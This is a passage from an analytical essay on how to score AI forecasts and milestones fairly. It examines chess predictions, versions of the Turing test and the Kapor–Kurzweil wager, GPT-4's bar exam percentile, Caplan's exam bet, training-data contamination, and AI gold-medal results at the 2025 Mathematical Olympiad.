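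But the change from 1% to 50% also measures how wrong they had been. Anyone who had said that chess required general intelligence was wrong about chess, and their record should include that mistake. When the same person says that another task needs general intelligence, perhaps Winograd schemas (sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader resolves by common sense), it helps to know how their last such claim turned out. Such claims also affect predictions about dates, because anyone who thinks that chess needs general intelligence, and that general intelligence is a century away, will expect human champions to keep beating computers for a century.

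Optimists had made a related mistake. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) recall that researchers used to argue that serious progress in chess would necessarily bring many insights and techniques for solving real-world problems, to which they respond "well, no." They also list chess, arithmetic, memory and theorem proving as signs of intelligence that fell into disuse once machines outperformed people at them. The discovery that chess was a poor proxy therefore counts equally against sceptics who thought that only a general intelligence could win and optimists who expected a winning program to bring general intelligence closer.

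The refutation depends on the machine lacking general intelligence. That was easy to establish for Deep Blue, but it is much harder for a system that plays chess, writes software and discusses poetry. If such a system had been the first to beat Kasparov, people would have argued over whether it refuted or confirmed Hofstadter's forecast.

### Scoring the forecasters on their own words

The table scores each statement as its author made it, then scores a paraphrase that a hurried reader might accept.

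| Forecaster | What he wrote | Score | A paraphrase | Score for the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, with Newell | A computer will be world chess champion by November 1967, unless the rules bar it | Missed | "Simon predicted that a computer would beat the world champion" | Right, in 1997 |
| Dreyfus, on programs | No chess program in 1965 can play even amateur chess | Not a forecast | "Dreyfus said that computers can't play amateur chess" | Wrong, in 1967 |
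| Dreyfus, on digital computers | Chess is open to them to only a small extent, and significant developments need another kind of machine | Wrong, by 1997 at the latest | "Dreyfus warned that AI researchers were too optimistic" | Right |
| Hofstadter | A program that can beat anyone will not be only a chess player | Wrong, from 1997 | "Hofstadter said that programs might one day beat anyone at chess" | Right |

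Each paraphrase is hard to spot because it keeps something the man wrote. The one for Simon leaves out the deadline, and the one for Hofstadter leaves out the condition that made his answer interesting. Dreyfus needs two rows because he made two statements, a description of 1965 and a claim about digital computers, and people often defend or attack only one of them. The claim about digital computers is the one to score. His defenders can cite the description to say that he predicted nothing, and his critics can quote it without its date to make him look foolish for losing to Mac Hack.

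Even a blunt forecast can be scored in different ways. In 1989 a French magazine asked Kasparov whether a computer would one day be world champion. Chess History's *Chess and Computers* translates his reply as "Ridiculous!", followed by the boast "Never shall I be beaten". The boast failed in 1994 if losing a fast game counts, in February 1996 if the game must be at normal tournament speed, or in May 1997 if he had to lose a whole match at that speed. But his answer to the magazine's question has been right so far if "champion" means the holder of the title, which no computer has held.

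## Comparing the test taken with the test named: the Turing test

Deep Blue's win was easy to judge because everyone plays chess by the same rules, whereas the Turing test has no agreed rules. In most versions, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and tries to tell it from a person, but organisers have chosen different conversation lengths, kinds of interrogator and pass marks. Two people can both say that a machine "passed the Turing test" and mean events with little in common. Once the judge has a forecast's original wording, the second step is therefore to compare the test the machine took with the test the forecaster named.

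### Turing's test and Turing's forecast

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He began with a game in which a man and a woman, both out of sight, answer written questions from an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then put a machine in the man's place. His criterion was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as when a man and a woman play.

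Several pages later, Turing predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to programme computers to play the game so well that an average interrogator would identify the players correctly at most 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning.

People often mistake this forecast for the criterion. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on a newer version of the game, points out that the five minutes and the 70% are part of the forecast only. A machine that interrogators correctly identify 68 times in 100 fulfils the forecast. But it fails the test if they correctly identify the man only 55 times in 100 when he plays, because it fools them less often than he does.

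The forecast also contains a seldom-quoted condition, a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup>. Turing measured capacity in binary digits, so this is about 125 megabytes. LLaMa-3.1-405B, a language model that later did well in the game, consists of about 405 billion numbers and would need some 400 times that capacity even if each number took up only one binary digit. On the strictest reading, large language models therefore can't fulfil the forecast. It is more reasonable to treat the figure as Turing's estimate of how much storage the job would need. That estimate was far too low, but a judge can still score his prediction about interrogators.

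### The Kapor–Kurzweil wager

The Loebner Prize, which began in 1991, was a contest based on the Turing test. It gave a medal each year to the program that seemed most human, even if it fooled nobody, so winning did not mean passing the test. Its rules also changed over the years.

Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor were much more precise. In 2002 Kapor predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil bet that one would. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stake at $20,000. Under the rules, which Kurzweil published in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002), the winnings go to a charity of the winner's choice.

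Three interrogators each chat for two hours with each of four candidates, the computer and three people whom the rules call foils. That makes eight hours per interrogator and 24 hours in all. The computer has to succeed in two ways:

- At least two of the three interrogators must decide that it is human.
- Each interrogator ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two foils.

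The ranking makes it harder for a computer to win just because the interrogators are credulous. If they give the computer ranks of 2, 3 and 1, its median is 2. If the foils' medians are 4, 3 and 2, the computer ties with one foil and trails the other two, so it fails even if all three interrogators called it human.

Even a perfect imitation could fail this part. Suppose that the interrogators can't tell the candidates apart and rank them at random. Half the time the computer's median is 3 or 4, and it passes, because two foils can't both have a median of 4. Its median is 2 in 11 cases out of 32, and it passes in 2/11 of those. With a median of 1 it always fails. Its chance of passing is

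$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{11}{32} \times \frac{2}{11} = \frac{9}{16}$$

or about 56%. This matters because the rules require at least three such trials in a session but don't state how many the computer must pass. On the ranking alone, a perfect imitation would have an 18% chance of passing all three and a 92% chance of passing at least one. Kapor and Kurzweil would do well to settle the point before a computer sits the test.

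The rules do settle the deadline. They give Kurzweil until the end of 2029, although Kapor's "by 2029" could mean before that year begins. A committee of three, one chosen by each side and one neutral, fills in the details. The rules can change only for a few listed reasons, one of which is that they don't fit Turing's intention of detecting human-level intelligence. The loser could try to use that clause after a close result.

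The question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), on the forecasting website Metaculus, asks whether a computer will meet these terms before 2030. The site's forecasters have given this an 85% chance.

### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014 the organisers of a contest at the Royal Society in London announced that a program had passed the Turing test for the first time. The program, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa in Ukraine. According to the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), 30 interrogators each typed to a machine and a person at once for five minutes. The organisers required a program to fool more than 30% of them to pass, and Eugene fooled 33%.

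The 30% mark comes from Turing's forecast that interrogators would be right at most 70% of the time. The organisers tested this forecast but announced the result as a pass of the Turing test. To apply Turing's criterion, they would also have had to measure how often interrogators are wrong when both players are human.

The organisers' claim is better as a claim about Turing's forecast, but still weak. RUSSOFT's *Did ‘Eugene Goostman’ Pass the Turing Test?* (2014) reports that the program fooled 10 of 30 interrogators, so the other 20, or 67%, were right. That is within Turing's limit, though 14 years late. If one more interrogator had spotted the program, it would have missed the organisers' mark.

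Eugene was also the best of five programs in the contest. A program that fools a quarter of interrogators in the long run will fool at least 10 out of 30 about one time in five. If all five programs had been that good, and their results independent, the chance that at least one reached 10 would have been

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^5 \approx 0.67$$

so the organisers could easily have announced a pass without any program being good enough to deserve it.

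Critics focused on Eugene's persona as a 13-year-old boy. Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) reported the complaint that the persona masked odd answers. Eugene's lead developer, Vladimir Veselov, had chosen the age partly because it made it "perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything", and he told the press that the program was no leap forward for AI. Turing didn't forbid personas, but he valued his method because it let the interrogator ask about almost any field of human endeavour, and a 13-year-old can plead ignorance of most of them.

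Kurzweil could have used the announcement to claim an early win, but he found the program lacking, posted a transcript of a conversation with it, and expected a long run of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* The Daily Dot also explained why Kapor owed nothing, though it gave the wager's total interview time as eight hours, which is the time for only one interrogator.

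### Language models play the game

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, began with a simpler game in which the interrogator talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) found that OpenAI's GPT-4, with the best of their prompts, passed as human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people and 22% for ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) ran a five-minute version in which GPT-4 passed as human 54% of the time. They counted this as a pass of the two-player test, although real people passed as human 67% of the time.

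An online game with over 1.5 million players also gave each player one partner at a time. *Who are you?* reports that players recognised a machine in only 60% of games against one, but they had two minutes and nobody to compare it with. In such a game, every machine will fool an interrogator who calls everyone human. Turing's version prevents this by making the interrogator choose which of two partners is the human.

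Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, restored the interrogator's choice between a person and a machine. They released their first results in 2025. The interrogators, 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants, typed to both side by side for up to five minutes and then picked the one they thought was human. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had instructions to act as a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang, and interrogators picked it over the real person in 73% of games. They picked LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same instructions, in 56%.

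Without the persona, the models were given only the game's rules, some recent news and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. GPT-4.5's win rate fell to 36% and LLaMa's to 38%. ELIZA's was 23%.

Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a persona doesn't invalidate the pass, because every AI system needs some programming and a language model with no prompt would admit to being one. Turing's terms support them, since he asked whether a computer could play well given "an appropriate programme", and a persona prompt is part of one. Jones and Bergen concede that the human players had no such help and might have matched GPT-4.5 if told to act as introverted 19-year-olds.

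The persona matters less to Turing's forecast than the headlines suggest. Interrogators facing GPT-4.5 without it were right 64% of the time, which is within the 70% limit in Turing's forecast. The undergraduates alone were right 72% of the time, so whether GPT-4.5 met the forecast without the persona depends on who counts as an "average interrogator".

Turing's forecast set a low bar. The online participants mistook ELIZA, a 1960s program, for the human in 20 of 73 games, and two more mistakes would have put it within his limit. A machine can therefore nearly fulfill the forecast without coming close to passing the test.

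### Longer tests in 2026

The five-minute games in the first experiments had a median of only eight messages, so Jones and Bergen ran a 15-minute version with 205 online participants. They replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with its successor, GPT-5, and kept the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of games, LLaMa won 56%, and ELIZA fell to 17%. The extra time helped interrogators spot ELIZA but not the stronger programs, though the results are hard to compare directly with the earlier ones because one model and the participants changed.

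In a test conducted in Finnish, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, set no time limit for their 36 interrogators, and games lasted from 30 to 100 minutes. The machine, ChatGPT 5.2, wrote its own persona prompt after the researchers described the experiment to it. In the final verdicts, 17 interrogators were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

The researchers had expected the machine to fail, because Finnish is less common in training data and everyday Finnish differs considerably from the written language. Since they registered that prediction and the criterion before the test, and afterwards reported that the machine had passed, a judge has little left to decide.

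Their criterion was lenient, however. The machine passed if interrogators did not do significantly better than chance, and a small study is less likely to detect that they did. The interrogators' score, calculated as right verdicts minus wrong ones divided by the total, was 0.03. With 36 interrogators, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, and a score of 0.36 would mean 68% correct if nobody was undecided. The result therefore doesn't rule out a real ability to spot the machine, though even 68% would be within the limit in Turing's forecast.

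Jones and Bergen also treated a result no better than chance as a pass, but they included ELIZA to check that their interrogators could recognise a bad imitation. The Finnish study had no such check. Its model also received the length of the human's answer, which may have made imitation easier.

A large test is not necessarily comparable with Turing's. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap between humans* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports 72,191 tests with 1,916 human interrogators, but conversation was only one of six tasks, which also included captioning images and estimating colours.

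### The conditions side by side

The first two rows of this table keep Turing's test apart from his forecast. The others show how far later tests departed from both.

| Test | Length of conversation | Kind of interrogator | Number of interrogators | Pass mark | Persona allowed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's criterion | Not stated | Of either sex | Not stated | Wrong as often as when a man and a woman play | The machine takes the man's part | No deadline |
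| Turing's forecast | Five minutes | Average | Not stated | Right no more than 70% of the time | Not mentioned | About 2000 |
| Wager between Kapor and Kurzweil | Two hours with each of four candidates | Chosen by the committee | 3 per trial | Two of three fooled, and a median rank at least equal to two foils' | Yes, invented life stories | End of 2029 |
| University of Reading | Five minutes | Invited judges, including an actor and a lord | 30 | More than 30% fooled | Yes, a boy of 13 | June 2014 |
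| Jones and Bergen, first experiments | Five minutes | Undergraduates and paid online participants | 284 | Interrogators no better than chance | Yes, in some games | 2025 |
| Jones and Bergen, longer version | 15 minutes | Paid online participants | 205 | Interrogators no better than chance | Yes | 2026 |
| Segersven and Henttonen | No limit (30–100 minutes) | Volunteers from a Finnish university's database | 36 | Interrogators no better than chance | Yes, written by the model | May 2026 |

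The judge can now score each result against Turing's forecast.

| Machine | Interrogators who were right | Was Turing's forecast met? |
|---|---|---|
| Eugene Goostman, 2014 | 67% | On the figures, 14 years late, but on weak evidence |
| GPT-4.5 with a persona, 2025 | 27% | Yes, about 25 years late |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona, 2025 | 64% | Yes overall, about 25 years late, but not among undergraduates |
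| GPT-5 with a persona, 2026 | 41% | Yes, about 26 years late, and with three times as long to ask questions |
| ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, 2026 | 47% | Yes, 26 years late |

Turing's forecast therefore came true about a quarter of a century late. A lenient judge could say it came true in 2014, or in 2023 if the single-partner games count, but even 2014 was 64 years after he wrote, later than his "about fifty years".

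None of the tests meets the Kapor–Kurzweil terms. The Finnish games came closest in length, but even the longest fell short of the two hours each interrogator must spend with each candidate, and none included three foils or a ranking. Kurzweil has not won the bet yet, and Kapor can't win it until the end of 2029.

### Was it always a poor test?

After the 2025 result, people could accept that a machine had passed the Turing test and still deny that passing meant much. Whether they were moving the goalposts depends on when they first expressed that doubt about the test.

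Some objections are much older than the machines. Segersven and Henttonen trace the complaint that passing shows only surface mimicry to the philosophers John Searle (1980) and Ned Block (1981). Anyone who held that view then can repeat it now without changing their standard. Turing himself raised the opposite objection, that the game might be unfair to a machine that thinks differently from people.

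Two blog posts from 2014 also criticized the test. *Turing Test 2014* (2014) called it "more of a gimmick", and *Chattbot Eugene passes Turing Test* (2014) called it outdated and quoted the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that it was "too much Disney and too little science". Both posts were responses to a claimed pass, so they are weaker evidence of a settled view than Searle's and Block's papers, but they were published years before language models did well.

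In 2023, when their best version of GPT-4 was still well behind people, Jones and Bergen wrote of the test's "known limitations as a test of intelligence" and found that interrogators mostly judged style and emotional traits. After the 2026 publication, Neuroscience News' *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time* quoted the team as saying that the result "forces us to rethink what it measures". The team already had doubts about what the test measures, although the quote sounds like a change of mind.

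BGR's *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans* criticized the test only when the result came out, calling it "somewhat antiquated" and not "the most scientific". Its complaints about subjective interrogators are fair, but they were equally fair in 1950. Still, there is no earlier forecast by its writer to compare them with, so a judge can't say that the writer moved the goalposts.

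In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a reader declined to call the 2025 result a pass until a machine had met further conditions. Anyone judging whether the milestone was met would need to know where such conditions came from. Requiring two-hour interviews applies a standard that Kapor and Kurzweil published in 2002, but adding a condition first thought of in 2025 would tighten the test.

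An optimist can reply that the muted response is the AI effect. The test had been the best-known milestone in AI for decades, and when a machine reached it, attention turned to the test's flaws. Some evidence from the games supports this reply. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, although Turing had imagined questions about chess, sums and poetry. Far more asked about daily life, opinions and feelings. The researchers suggest that as computers came to excel at logic and numbers, people began to see social intelligence as the hardest human quality to imitate. Santoro and Monin found much the same shift among people who had only read about AI.

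The reply is fair against anyone who treated the test as decisive before 2025 and as trivial afterwards. It doesn't apply to Searle or Block, and it doesn't explain all of the public's indifference. By 2025 millions of people had been chatting with such models for more than two years, so they may not have been surprised.

Forecasts are also difficult because interrogators choose the questions, which Hernández-Orallo calls the set of tasks M, so the test can become harder without any change to its rules. Segersven and Henttonen recorded 23 occasions when interrogators took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and only two of those judgements were right. Once people learn that machines write good slang, they will look for something else, and a model that passed in 2026 might fail in 2029. A judge who records a pass should therefore include the year and who asked the questions.

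Turing made a second forecast, about public opinion. He expected that by the end of the century "one will be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted." That had not happened by 2000, and anyone who says today that machines think can still expect to be contradicted. The AI effect makes this forecast harder to fulfil, because each success by a machine can change what people mean by thinking. A poll would be a sensible way to resolve this forecast, although Turing thought it absurd to use a Gallup poll to settle whether machines can think.

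## Reading exam results: the bar exam, university exams and the Mathematical Olympiad

Exams avoid the main problem with the Turing test, because examiners fix the questions in advance and many people sit the same paper. But people can still disagree about whether a score meets a milestone, because they may compare the machine with different groups of people, have different views on who should mark its answers, or suspect that it had seen the questions before.

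### The bar exam

Most Americans who want to practise law must first pass a bar exam. Many states use the Uniform Bar Exam, which has 200 multiple-choice questions and a written half with six essays and two practical exercises. Each half is worth 200 points, and the most common pass mark is 270 out of 400.

In March 2023, OpenAI reported in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that GPT-4 had scored 298 on a simulated bar exam, higher than about 90% of test takers. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, higher than about 10%.

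The bar exam's organisers don't publish percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its 90th-percentile figure for GPT-4. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found a likely origin in a draft paper by the researchers who had given GPT-4 the exam, where a footnote mentioned a percentile chart from a recent sitting. Illinois used to publish such charts, and its February 2019 chart put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

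Most people who sit the bar exam in February have already failed it in July. The median score in Illinois was about 264 in February and 282 in July, so GPT-4's score of 298 ranks much higher against the February group. Martínez estimated GPT-4's percentile against four groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | 90th | 95th | 69th |
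| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve. The step from first-time takers to those who passed is simple arithmetic. About 62% of first-time takers score below 298, and about 31% score below the pass mark of 270. Removing those who fail leaves 69% of the original group, of whom GPT-4 beats

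$$\frac{62 - 31}{100 - 31} \approx 45\%$$

Each row compares the same GPT-4 answers with a different group. A forecast that AI would outscore most people taking the exam is correct for the first three groups, but a forecast that it would outscore most newly qualified lawyers narrowly fails. NYSBA's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* quotes Martínez as recommending the group that passed for comparing GPT-4 with actual lawyers. OpenAI claimed only that GPT-4 beat test takers, so first-time takers are a fairer group for judging its claim, and GPT-4 ranks far below the 90th percentile among them.

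Martínez also questioned the score itself. He repeated the multiple-choice half and got almost the same accuracy as the original researchers, 75.6% against 75.7%. The written half was harder to defend. The researchers had marked GPT-4's essays themselves, without the official marking guide or the training that bar examiners receive, and at first they knew which answers were GPT-4's. They had compared the essays with sample good answers from Maryland, whose own scores nobody knew. The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion about the percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*

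The doubts about marking probably don't change the conclusion that GPT-4 passed. It scored 158 on multiple choice, so it needed only 112 on the written half to reach 270, and the researchers gave it 140. It would have missed 270 only if they had overrated its written answers by more than 28 points. Martínez's estimates would put a written score of 112 near the bottom 4% of first-time takers. The ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* also noted that the total cleared Arizona's unusually high pass mark of 273.

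GPT-4, released in 2023, passed the bar exam, so a prediction that no AI would do so by that year was wrong. Saying that it scored in the 90th percentile exaggerates the result. Nor does a 2023 result describe AI today. By 2025, companies were announcing results from the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the questions are much harder and the competitors much stronger.

### Caplan's economics exams

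Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT his autumn 2022 midterm exam in labour economics, and it earned a D. He thought that new technologies are oversold at least 95% of the time. In *AI Bet*, Caplan set out the terms of a bet with Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses, allow it one attempt at each, and grade the answers as if a student had written them. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A on at least five. Barnett paid his $500 stake in January 2023.

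Three months later GPT-4 took the autumn exam and earned 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. Caplan admitted his "no small dismay" in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, on his blog Bet On It. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett had graded a separate attempt, trying to be as strict as Caplan. He also gave it an A, though not by a wide margin, and wasn't yet sure that GPT-4 could win the bet.

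Other economics exams produced different results. ChatGPT scored zero out of 90 on questions from a University of Rochester economist's final exams, as he reported in *ChatGPT fails economics* (2023) on his blog, The Big Questions. GPT-4 then scored four, according to his post *GPT-4 Fails Economics*. One reader of the blog argued that Caplan's exam mostly tested whether the machine could repeat Caplan's political views, which it could have learned from Caplan's own blog.

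The reader may be right that Caplan's exams are a poor proxy for skill in economics, but the bet is about those exams, so an A on them still counts. The Rochester result doesn't help Caplan win the bet either. Both the reader's complaint and the Rochester result are relevant to whether GPT-4 understood economics in 2023.

GPT-4's early success did not win Barnett the bet either. The terms require five A's on the six latest midterms, and the deadline is still more than two years away. The terms also have two gaps. First, Caplan grades the exams although he has a stake in the result, and he knows which answers come from a machine. His 2023 grades went against his own interest, which is some evidence of his honesty, but mixing the AI's answers with students' answers would be a better safeguard. Second, Barnett may choose any AI, and a reader of Bet On It asked in a comment whether that could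 include one trained on Caplan's lectures and old midterms. The published terms should answer that before anyone runs the test.

### Had it seen the questions?

When GPT-4 got its A, Caplan first suspected that his blog post about the autumn exam had entered its training data. The presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data is called contamination. It matters because a model can reproduce an answer it has seen without being able to work it out.

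Friends assured Caplan that GPT-4 had no new training data, but he checked by giving it his latest exam, which was too recent for the model to have seen. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (Caplan, 2023) reports a score of 74 out of 90, where an A began at 50. Caplan's objection about training data was a good one because a new exam could test it, and he accepted the result.

A new exam is the best test for contamination, and outsiders can run it without the company's help. A company that has the training data can also search it for passages from the exam and recalculate the score without any matching questions. OpenAI reported such checks for the standard benchmarks in its technical report. This kind of search can miss reworded or translated questions, and outsiders can't repeat it unless the company shares the data. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a paper on language models in legal practice,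 objected that OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4's training made its bar exam result impossible to evaluate fully.

Another test compares old questions with new ones of equal difficulty. Suppose that a model answers 90% of the old questions correctly but only 60% of the new ones. If it has memorised a share m of the old answers and solves the rest as well as it solves new questions, then

$$m + 0.6(1 - m) = 0.9$$

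which gives m = 0.75. In that case the model has memorised three quarters of the old exam, and 60% is the better estimate of its ability. If it scores 88% on the new questions, contamination explains almost nothing. The comparison depends on the two sets being equally hard, which is easier to arrange for school arithmetic than for legal essays.

Some checks for whether a model has already seen an exam's questions can be inconclusive. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) first tested language models on bar questions without any extra training, partly for this purpose. A high score at that stage could mean either that the model had seen the questions or that it knew the law. A score near random guessing would be more informative, since it would suggest that the model had not memorised the answers.

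People also use "contamination" too loosely. Martínez pointed out that GPT-4 effectively takes the bar exam open-book because it has absorbed so much legal text. That is a fair reason not to compare its memory with a lawyer's, but reading law books isn't the same as seeing the exam. Human competitors also study past problems. A commenter on *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* recalled a Physics Olympiad contestant who was a "mobile library" of them. Anyone who would not disqualify that contestant can't consistently disqualify a model for having studied past papers.

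The objection that exam questions leaked to the model can be checked if the objector names the questions that might have leaked and explains how they could have reached the model. It becomes an excuse if the examiners wrote the questions after the company finished training, or if the objector repeats it after the model has passed a new exam. If only the company can check and it refuses, the judge should record that the doubt remains. The refusal doesn't show that questions leaked, but the company can't expect full credit for a result it won't let others examine.

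### Silver in 2024, gold in 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students. Its problems are new each year, so contamination is mostly not a concern if the AI existed before the contest. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. About one contestant in twelve wins gold.

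In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its systems had reached silver-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. They solved four of the six, for 28 points, one point short of gold. But people first had to translate the problems into a formal language in which a computer can check proofs line by line, and the systems took up to three days on some problems. That is well over the contest's time limit, and a student given three days would also do better, so the result is not a silver medal under contest rules.

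The 2025 results came under conditions much closer to those of the contest. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei, who announced that an experimental language model had written its proofs in ordinary language, under the same time limits as the students and without tools or the internet. It scored 35, the minimum for gold that year. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI announced its result right after the closing ceremony, while DeepMind waited until the following Monday. DeepMind's model also scored 35.

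The two companies differed mainly in who marked the proofs.

| Result | Time allowed | Form of the problems | Who marked the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2024 (28 points) | Up to three days | People translated them into formal language | Two mathematicians, using the contest's rules |
| OpenAI, 2025 (35 points) | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Official text | Former medallists whom OpenAI recruited |
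| DeepMind, 2025 (35 points) | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Official text | The contest's own markers |

In June 2025 the mathematician Joseph Myers wrote in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), a forum for users of a formal proof language, that the people who marked the students' work on a problem should also mark the AI's. He added that an AI making several attempts should choose which one to submit, because people could otherwise pick the best of a hundred. Myers set that standard before anyone had announced a result, so applying it to OpenAI is not moving the goalposts. By his standard DeepMind's marking is better evidence, though there's no particular reason to think OpenAI's markers were wrong.

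New Scientist (2025) reported that some mathematicians were also cautious because neither company had explained its methods in detail. That is a reason to want more information about how the models work, but contest markers grade only the proofs. Before comparing the perfect scores that companies claimed in 2026 with the 2025 results, a judge should again establish the time limit, the form of the problems and who did the marking.

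### What Yudkowsky and Christiano forecast

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two well-known writers on AI risk, had disagreed about this milestone since November 2021. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, written in early 2022, Christiano gave an AI an 8% chance of winning gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

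Part of the criterion for Christiano's bet came from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed contest for AI. The challenge's draft rules required proofs in Lean, a formal proof language, and an open-source AI released before the first day of the Olympiad. Christiano's summary of the bet referred to the challenge's "time controls etc.", and a strict judge could argue that "etc." includes all of those rules. On that reading, nobody succeeded. On 21 July 2025, Eric Wieser wrote on the Lean forum that he didn't think anyone was claiming to have met the challenge's conditions.

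Yudkowsky, however, had called the open-source rule a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and said that his forecast was about whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. He dropped the condition years before anyone could benefit, so he wasn't loosening the criteria to fit a result. The text is less clear about the Lean requirement, but a commenter on the post reported that the market on their disagreement had resolved yes "with Paul confirming." Christiano had the most to gain from a strict reading, so his agreement is good evidence that both men had meant the mathematical ability.

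Yudkowsky therefore came out ahead, but he did not predict a gold medal. He thought there was an 84% chance that it wouldn't happen. He gets credit for being less surprised than Christiano, who proposed measuring the difference in bits, where one bit doubles the weight that an observer gives to one forecaster relative to the other. Yudkowsky earned

$$\log_2 \frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1 \text{ bit}$$

If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. He cautioned that neither forecaster had thought carefully about the question, so an observer might reasonably change the weights they give the two forecasters much less.

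Christiano was also right about the hardest problem, usually the sixth. He had given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve it at one of the same contests, and the two companies' 2025 models solved the first five problems but failed on the sixth. In his post, he had also ruled out giving Yudkowsky any credit for a silver medal, so neither of them could count DeepMind's 2024 result as a partial win.

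Before the result, Christiano wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society enormously) by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He and several commenters also worried that a narrow program could win gold in a year when the problems happened to suit computers. One commenter calculated that such a program could have scored 35 on the 2015 paper. OpenAI's claim that its 2025 model used general methods makes that worry less relevant, though outsiders couldn't verify it.

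### One result, several resolutions

Forecasting sites asked several versions of the same question, and a gold-level result could resolve one version yes and another no.

| Question | Condition besides a gold-level score | Position after the 2025 results |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, on the Yudkowsky–Christiano disagreement | Either man acknowledges success by an AI built before the contest | Yes |
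| Manifold, on AI accessible to the public | Some outsiders could use the AI before the contest | No |
| Metaculus | The AI is open-source | Still open in August 2025 |
| Polymarket | An AI wins the Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize | Last recorded trades priced "No" at 99.9 cents |

The first question nearly caused a dispute over contamination. In early 2025, a trader on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* argued that a new model could win by solving the 2024 problems, provided it hadn't seen them. Another replied that the AI had to exist before the contest it sat. Christiano settled the matter by saying he would count only the 2025 contest. He wasn't tightening the standard, because his original wording had specified "an AI built before the IMO".

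The Metaculus question *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) states in its title that the AI must be open-source. Other questions were easier to misread. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* shows that the Polymarket question asked whether "any AI" would win gold, but named the Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize as its sources. The AIMO Prize offers $5 million to the first publicly shared AI that reaches gold standard in a competition its organisers approve. Neither company's result qualified. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* summarised its rules as a yes if an AI "has won the gold medal", but the full contract, *IMOAI*, pays only if an AI wins one of the two named challenges. A trader who read only the summary could reasonably feel cheated, but the contract included the narrower condition from the start.

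Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved no on 29 July because publicly available models had fallen well short of gold in an independent evaluation. A trader pointed to a new paper in which researchers had got much better results from a publicly available model. The question's creator replied that the researchers had given the model hints and sampled many answers, and that he could make any model solve all six problems by putting the solutions in the prompt and asking it to repeat them.

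Hints of this kind can have the same effect as contaminated training data, because people who know the answers pass some of that knowledge to the model. The creator also promised that if the same prompting strategy brought the same models to gold or close to it on the 2026 problems, he would admit his mistake and pay everyone who had bet on yes twice what they would have won.

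## Telling a fair change of standard from an unfair one

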